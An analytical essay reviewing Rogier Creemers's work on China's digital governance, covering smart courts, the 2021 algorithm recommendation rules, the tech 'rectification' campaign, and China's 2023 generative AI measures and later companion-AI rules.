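The 2025 introduction supports Creemers's earlier worry about data. Yu and Creemers describe local officials who spend so much time entering data that they have little left for work in the streets. Some officials falsify records to meet targets or deceive their superiors. China's leaders had hoped that digital systems would free them from unreliable local reports, but when the same local officials enter the data, the leaders still depend on unreliable reports.

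The introduction is less careful about social credit. Yu and Creemers write that the system is best known for scores that put low scorers on blacklists, but they do not repeat Creemers's warning in his 2020 report that scores and blacklists have no straightforward connection. They also group the system with the health codes as using "big data-driven" scoring, although they acknowledge elsewhere in the chapter that parts of it rely on traditional bureaucratic methods.

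Yu and Creemers write that digital reforms have strengthened the party-state's hold over the judiciary while seeming to make it more professional. Creemers had expected automated decisions to threaten the Party's authority. Fan Yang's chapter in their book covers alert platforms, evidence review and automated court inspection. Such tools can make judges easier to supervise while leaving the verdict to them. So far, they seem to threaten the discretion of individual judges more than that of the Party.

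This fits the contrast that Yu and Creemers find in official texts between the "rule of law" and the "rule of man". They think the leadership wants law to make officials more consistent, but not to place real limits on the state. A program that flags unusual judgments would serve the goal of consistency well.

### Ideology and other explanations

Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, focused his chapter for Nesta on local governments. Hangzhou opened an "AI Town" eleven days before the State Council released the 2017 plan, and Hefei's zone for speech technology dates from 2012. Local targets for the core AI industry in 2020 added up to 429 billion yuan, nearly three times the national target. Some of these targets were for show. Sichuan's was twice Beijing's, although Beijing had more than twenty times as many AI firms.

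Competition between local leaders explains these numbers better than *guilü* does. But Ding mainly explains who promotes the AI industry, while Creemers asks why the leadership wants AI in government. Both explanations apply in Hangzhou, where local ambition produced a tool for the kind of early warning that the State Council wanted. In 2019, the AI Town gave its largest grants for research and for office costs to an Alibaba subsidiary that used big data to detect risks to public safety.

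Jinghan Zeng gives a simpler account in *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics* (2022), one that does not require a theory of objective social laws. Zeng argues that the leadership wants AI for growth, public services and surveillance because all three help it stay in power, and that these aims often conflict. Like Ding, Zeng sees AI strategy as mainly a bottom-up process.

Creemers reviewed Zeng's book in 2023 and was convinced by its argument that the strategy was more about prosperity than geopolitical power. He objected to treating policy as either top-down or bottom-up, because large policies often develop through "call and response" between the centre and the localities. He also thought digital policy was becoming more centralised, which could make Zeng's argument outdated, and he wanted more discussion of the private companies that hold most of the data on Chinese citizens.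 He did not criticise Zeng for leaving out *guilü*.

The wish for growth and stability is probably enough to explain why the leadership wants AI, but ideology may explain why it expects so much from data. The fullest support for this comes from *Smart courts, smart justice?* (Papagianneas 2024), a Leiden thesis that builds on Creemers's essay and analyses Chinese journal articles from 2014 to 2021. Papagianneas argues that the Party's belief in scientific objectivity gives it a strong affinity with automation. Papagianneas has also edited a book with Creemers, so the thesis is not a fully independent test.

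Papagianneas also explains governments' trust in numbers by factors that have little to do with Marxism. Governments everywhere rely on numbers more when social trust is low and superiors cannot easily check what their subordinates do. Creemers's history of social credit describes both conditions, so a leader in Beijing with no interest in systems theory might still have wanted the same databases.

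Some statements go beyond what a government would need to believe if it only wanted efficient or obedient courts. Cui Yadong, a former president of Shanghai's high court, said in 2019 that AI would turn justice into a real science. He may not have believed this himself, since Creemers notes that Party members have to show loyalty to official ideas whatever their private opinions.

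## Rules for algorithms and generative AI

Creemers thinks most Chinese technology rules are "rules of purpose", which aim at a specific outcome, such as less pressure on delivery drivers. A government that hopes to engineer society needs rules of this kind. A "rule of principle" instead establishes a general right or norm that binds everyone. Creemers drew the distinction in an interview with the journalist Kevin Schoenmakers, *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms* (2021), three weeks after the CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms.

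Creemers gives the example of privacy in Europe, which starts from a principle: residents have a fundamental right to privacy that they can invoke against a neighbour, a company or a government. Chinese regulators more often start with a problem and write duties for whoever is causing it, which makes their rules "fairly micro-managerial".

Creemers believes this way of regulating lets China wait and then act quickly. A few years earlier, Chinese contacts had told him that the government did not want to hold back a young industry. They said it would step in once the companies were rich enough to withstand regulation, and by then officials would know what they wanted to regulate. A practice that caused little trouble among 100 million users might be a serious problem among a billion, and regulators could then write new rules.

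The dates fit this account. The CAC published the draft algorithm rules in August 2021, and the final rules came out on 31 December. The generative AI rules went from draft to final version in three months. But the rules' legal rank may explain the speed just as well, since a regulator can issue ministry-level rules without going to the legislature. Paul Triolo, one of three commentators in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), wrote that some of China's rules on collecting and using data had been in the works for nearly five years.

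The Personal Information Protection Law fits the distinction less well. The legislature passed it a week before the algorithm draft came out, and it gives people general rights over their data, much as European law does. Creemers wrote in the same DigiChina collection that recent Chinese laws, including this one, strengthen consumers and employees while "making sure not to create strong enforceable rights" against the state. The distinction therefore seems more useful for identifying who must obey a Chinese rule than for predicting how general the rule will be.

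### What the 2021 draft asked of companies

Article 17 of the draft, in the translation by Toner and colleagues, required platforms that dispatch workers to "establish and perfect" their algorithms for allocating orders, pay, working time and rewards, and to protect workers' rights. Chinese media had reported widely on the plight of food delivery drivers, and Creemers compared their situation to that of Amazon warehouse workers whom managers time to the second. The draft article set no maximum hours, minimum pay or limit on delivery speed. The final version mentions pay, rest and holidays but still has no numbers, which leaves a great deal to the company.

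Article 18 bans unreasonable differences in price based on a customer's preferences or buying habits. The Chinese phrase for the practice is 大数据杀熟, which Creemers translates as "using big data to kill the mature". The victims are regular customers. An algorithm predicts that they will pay more than a newcomer for the same product, and they never see the lower price. Triolo added that owners of expensive phones could also pay more.

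Article 20 requires companies to file the algorithms of services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means services that can shape opinion or bring people together to act. Within ten working days of launch, a company must report the algorithm's type and field of use and submit a self-assessment. If the papers are complete, the CAC has thirty working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display. Incomplete papers are the draft's only ground for refusal, so filing is formally a duty to disclose and not a licence. Early in 2023, Creemers still found it unclear how the authorities would supervise the registered algorithms.

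In his DigiChina comment, Creemers pointed out that the draft rules were not meant for government bodies. The draft does not expressly exempt them, but it applies only to "Internet information services". That term covers social media, online shopping and ride-hailing, but would not normally cover a court's sentencing software or a police camera. Creemers told Schoenmakers that some limits on government use of facial recognition did exist, mostly in regional rules.

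He also thought the draft extended content control to something new, the order in which apps present information. Chinese authorities had long removed some information and produced their own propaganda, but order matters more now that people have far more to read and watch than they have time for. Under Article 11, companies must give prominence to material that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, in trending searches and in pop-up windows. Article 13 forbids them to manipulate the same trending lists to influence public opinion. Together, the two articles let companies adjust rankings only in the direction the Party wants.

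Creemers did not think this gave the authorities much new power. Propaganda officials already phoned media organisations to tell them what to prioritise, but the draft gave these instructions a legal basis and a fixed process. He attributed this change to Xi Jinping's wish for central control and discipline within the bureaucracy, and did not see it as a limit on the state.

The CAC also planned to grade algorithm providers by impact and supervise the higher-impact ones more strictly. It would consider their influence on public opinion, their number of users, the sensitivity of their data and how far they interfere with users' behaviour. Creemers compared this to China's existing graded system for protecting computer networks. He described the approach as an attempt to "pierce the corporate veil". In law, that phrase normally means holding owners liable for a company's debts, but he seems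 to mean that regulators would look inside the company at each algorithm.

Helen Toner, the third commentator, doubted that some of the consumer protections would work. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, selects videos to keep people watching, so it was unclear how it could comply with a ban on addictive algorithms. Users would have the right to edit the tags attached to them, but tags are only a small part of the data such an app has on them, and how long they watch each video matters at least as much. Toner expected that the only real option for users would be to switch personalisation off, and that few would want to.

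Creemers was more optimistic about the off switch. He told Schoenmakers that a company could not refuse service to someone who used the switch, but Article 15 of the draft contains no such protection.

Some of the language about rights is weaker in the final text, as translated in Creemers's update of the version by Toner and colleagues. The draft gave users "the right to require" an explanation and a remedy when an algorithm seriously affected them. The final version keeps a duty to explain but no longer calls it the user's right. The regulators also dropped a ban on discriminatory user tags. Both changes are consistent with Creemers's view that Chinese regulators care more about outcomes than about general rights.

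### The Great Rectification

The algorithm draft was part of a wave of regulation that affected China's consumer internet companies between 2020 and 2022. The wave coincided with a fall of about $1.5 trillion in their market value. Foreign media usually called it a crackdown. Creemers calls it "The Great Rectification" and explains why in *China's Tech Rectification* (2023), an article for The Wire China.

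Creemers argued that the word "crackdown" fits poorly because it suggests a temporary, coordinated attack, whereas many of the new duties were permanent and the coordination was easy to exaggerate. Robotics, biotechnology and corporate software were barely affected. Regulators often only applied existing law to companies that had escaped it. Labour law already covered the "996" schedule (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week), and many of the "new" rules for financial technology already applied to banks.

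In the academic article *The Great Rectification*, Creemers (2023) identified six goals of the campaign: managing economic risks, keeping control of content, responding to social concerns, correcting market imbalances, reducing foreign risks and supporting technological development. The algorithm draft clearly serves at least three of them. Article 11 is about content, Article 17 is about a social concern and Article 18 is about the market.

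Creemers thinks policy goals were only part of the motive. China's central bank was worried about the loans Ant made possible, and the CAC was worried about the data smart cars collect. Once one ministry acted, the others did not want to look idle. New rules could also bring a regulator a bigger budget, more staff and more prestige. His example is the State Administration for Market Regulation, a fairly new agency that used competition policy to raise its profile and set up an anti-monopoly bureau.

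The final algorithm rules fit this explanation. The CAC released the draft alone, but four agencies, including the market regulator, issued the final version. It added an article against using algorithms for monopolistic behaviour, which Graham Webster thought probably reflected the market regulator's role. This suggests that "rules of purpose" is too simple a label, because the same rules can help delivery drivers, aid censorship and support a regulator's budget request without anyone having to rank these aims. The new article doesn't prove that the market regulator was seeking prestige, since competition is its job.

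Creemers also sees differences in how carefully the regulators use their powers. When the market regulator fined Alibaba 18 billion yuan, it published a detailed legal argument. The CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan and seemed to Creemers to apply the law retroactively, because its decision cited conduct from 2015, six years before the relevant law was published.

The CAC is an unusual regulator because it also serves as the office of a Party commission on cyberspace. This may be one reason political content appears even in rules largely about shopping and delivery work.

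### Higher fines and the missing AI law

The fines in the 2021 draft ran from 5,000 to 30,000 yuan. Creemers explained that since 1996 ministries could not set business fines above 30,000 yuan, about $4,600, which he called "pocket change" for Alibaba. He thought the CAC might get around the limit by fining a company for each infraction, because one bad algorithm can affect 10 million customers.

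He described 30,000 yuan as the maximum fine for all non-criminal breaches, but the draft's fines do not apply to its articles on workers and prices. Regulators have to use other laws for those, some of which are much tougher. The Personal Information Protection Law also bans unreasonable price differences in automated decisions, and in serious cases it allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of a company's annual turnover.

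Creemers expected the limit on fines to rise, and it did within three months. In a notice of 15 November 2021, the State Council let ministries set fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where a breach harms people's health or financial security. The final algorithm rules set fines of 10,000 yuan to the new maximum of 100,000. The increase made little practical difference, given that Alibaba's competition fine was 180,000 times that maximum.

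Creemers also predicted that the algorithm rules would become legislation "in the not-too-distant future", perhaps through a revision of the consumer protection law. He says Chinese regulators often begin with ministry-level rules and small fines as a warning. Companies adjust, and then a law with serious penalties follows, as happened with data protection. The State Council's notice describes a similar path. If a ministry wants to keep a fine that needs a higher legal basis, it should ask for a law or a State Council regulation.

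Five years later, this has happened only in part. The clearest case is pricing, where State Council regulations under the consumer protection law have, since July 2024, forbidden businesses to charge people different prices for the same thing under the same conditions without their knowledge. This is close to what Creemers predicted, although it is a regulation rather than a revision of the law itself. Algorithm filing and the duties to delivery workers are still in the ministry-level rules of 2022.

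The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes an article on AI that mainly supports research and calls for better ethical norms and supervision. The amendment's higher fines may matter more. Regulators punish many breaches of the AI rules under this law, so the amendment raises the possible penalties without a new AI law. In the gravest cases, a company that fails to remove banned content can now be fined up to 10 million yuan.

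China still has no general AI law. If the legislature passes one, it will be a good test of Creemers's distinction, because its drafters will have to decide whether to set norms for every use of AI, including the government's own.

### The 2023 draft on generative AI

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC published draft rules for chatbots and other generative AI. Article 4, in DigiChina's translation, bans content that undermines state power or national unity, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, is obscene or false, or might upset the economic or social order. Generated content must reflect the "Socialist Core Values" and be "true and accurate".

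The provider "bears responsibility as the producer" of what its model generates. This includes companies that only offer other firms access to a model through an API, a connection between programs. Before launch, a provider must submit a security assessment to the CAC and complete the same algorithm filing that recommendation services do. It is also responsible for its training data, which may not infringe intellectual property. Using personal information generally requires consent, and the provider must be able to ensure the data's "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". If a model produces banned content, the provider has three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence.

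Creemers found the draft "unsurprising". In DigiChina's expert forum on the draft, he wrote that the CAC had issued very similar rules for every kind of online content since 2014, with the same lists of banned content, liability for large service providers and security requirements.

This is right about the banned content and the filing, but less so about liability. Earlier rules mostly made platforms police what their users posted. Under the 2023 draft, a company is responsible for what its chatbot writes as if the company had written it, which is a heavier burden when nobody can predict exactly what the chatbot will write.

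Creemers also leaves out training data, which Toner considered one of the most important new elements. The CAC's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI that creates or alters text, images, audio and video, had taken effect only three months earlier and covered training data briefly. Toner thought the new requirements were so broad that Chinese developers would struggle to assemble the huge datasets they needed to keep pace with foreign competitors.

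The deep synthesis rules already covered almost the same technologies. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argued that the CAC needed another set of rules so soon because regulators had written the deep synthesis rules with deepfakes in mind, and ChatGPT had shifted attention to text. He called the Chinese approach "vertical", with separate rules for each application, in contrast to the EU's "horizontal" AI Act, which covers most uses in one law. Under the vertical approach, regulators have to keep writing new rules, but they can reuse old tools such as algorithm filing.

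Sheehan's account explains the speed of Chinese regulation better than Creemers's, which credits the focus on purposes. By 2023 the CAC already had a filing system, standard lists of banned content and experienced staff. Without such tools, even a regulator with a clear purpose would have needed time to create them.

The final Interim Measures of July 2023 were considerably milder. Besides the exemption for research and internal use, the main changes were:

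- Providers must take effective steps to improve the quality of training data and the accuracy of output. They no longer have to guarantee either.
- Only services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and algorithm filing.
- The three-month deadline for retraining is gone, although providers must still correct the model and report illegal content.
- The draft's own fines are gone too. Regulators use the penalties in existing laws, and where there are none they can issue warnings or suspend the service.

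The rule for APIs, which Toner had been curious about, survived. Her forecast about data is hard to judge because regulators weakened the requirement before it took effect. Under the weaker version, at least, Chinese developers have come close to the best American models.

### Cars, chatbots and companions

Creemers also expected Chinese companies working under these rules to build more "task-specific" services and develop them inside existing products, whereas Western discussion of ChatGPT was about essays, jokes and political questions. Baidu had already announced partnerships with makers of cars and household goods for its chatbot Ernie. He expected the government to support companies developing uses in industry, services for disabled people, and healthcare and education in rural areas that lack doctors and teachers. Zac Haluza, another contributor to the forum, similarly thought developers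 might aim for "safe zones" such as industrial and administrative software.

Much of this happened. Chinese firms built AI into their products, and the AI Plus initiative later made such uses national policy. For example, TikTok's owner ByteDance recently added its video generator Seedance 2.0 to CapCut, its popular video-editing app, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

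But Chinese companies also make popular general chatbots. ByteDance's Doubao is the market leader in China, according to Ynetnews' *China delivers another ‘DeepSeek moment’* (2026), and chatbots from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have attracted attention around the world. Creemers was right that they would be subject to political censorship, but he seems to have overestimated how far censorship and industrial policy would steer companies away from general chatbots.

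The forecast was weakest on what users would want. Many people turned to AI for company, although Creemers had written that people don't usually "ask their car or toaster for relationship advice or political opinions". In April 2026, Chinese regulators issued separate rules for services that imitate a human companion, because they were concerned that users would become emotionally dependent on these services.

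The CAC had anticipated a version of this problem in Article 10 of the 2023 draft, which required providers to prevent "excessive reliance on or addiction to generated content" among all users. The final Measures limited this duty to minors. Less than three years later, the regulators returned to the subject with rules for one kind of service. This is probably the best example of the pattern Creemers described in 2021, in which officials hold back while an industry is young and act when they see a specific harm. It also illustrates Sheehan's complaint that regulators must write another set of rules for each new use of AI.

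Creemers sounded more worried by February 2026, when he told CNN that "the more capable these apps become, the more potentially harmful they become", according to Leiden University's *Rogier Creemers on CNN about Sundance 2.0* (2026). "Sundance" is almost certainly an error for Seedance. His comment points to a gap in the grading system he described in 2021. The 2022 rules grade a provider by its influence on opinion, its users, its data and its effect on behaviour, but not by how capable its software is. A powerful video generator with few users could therefore get a low grade until its videos began to spread.
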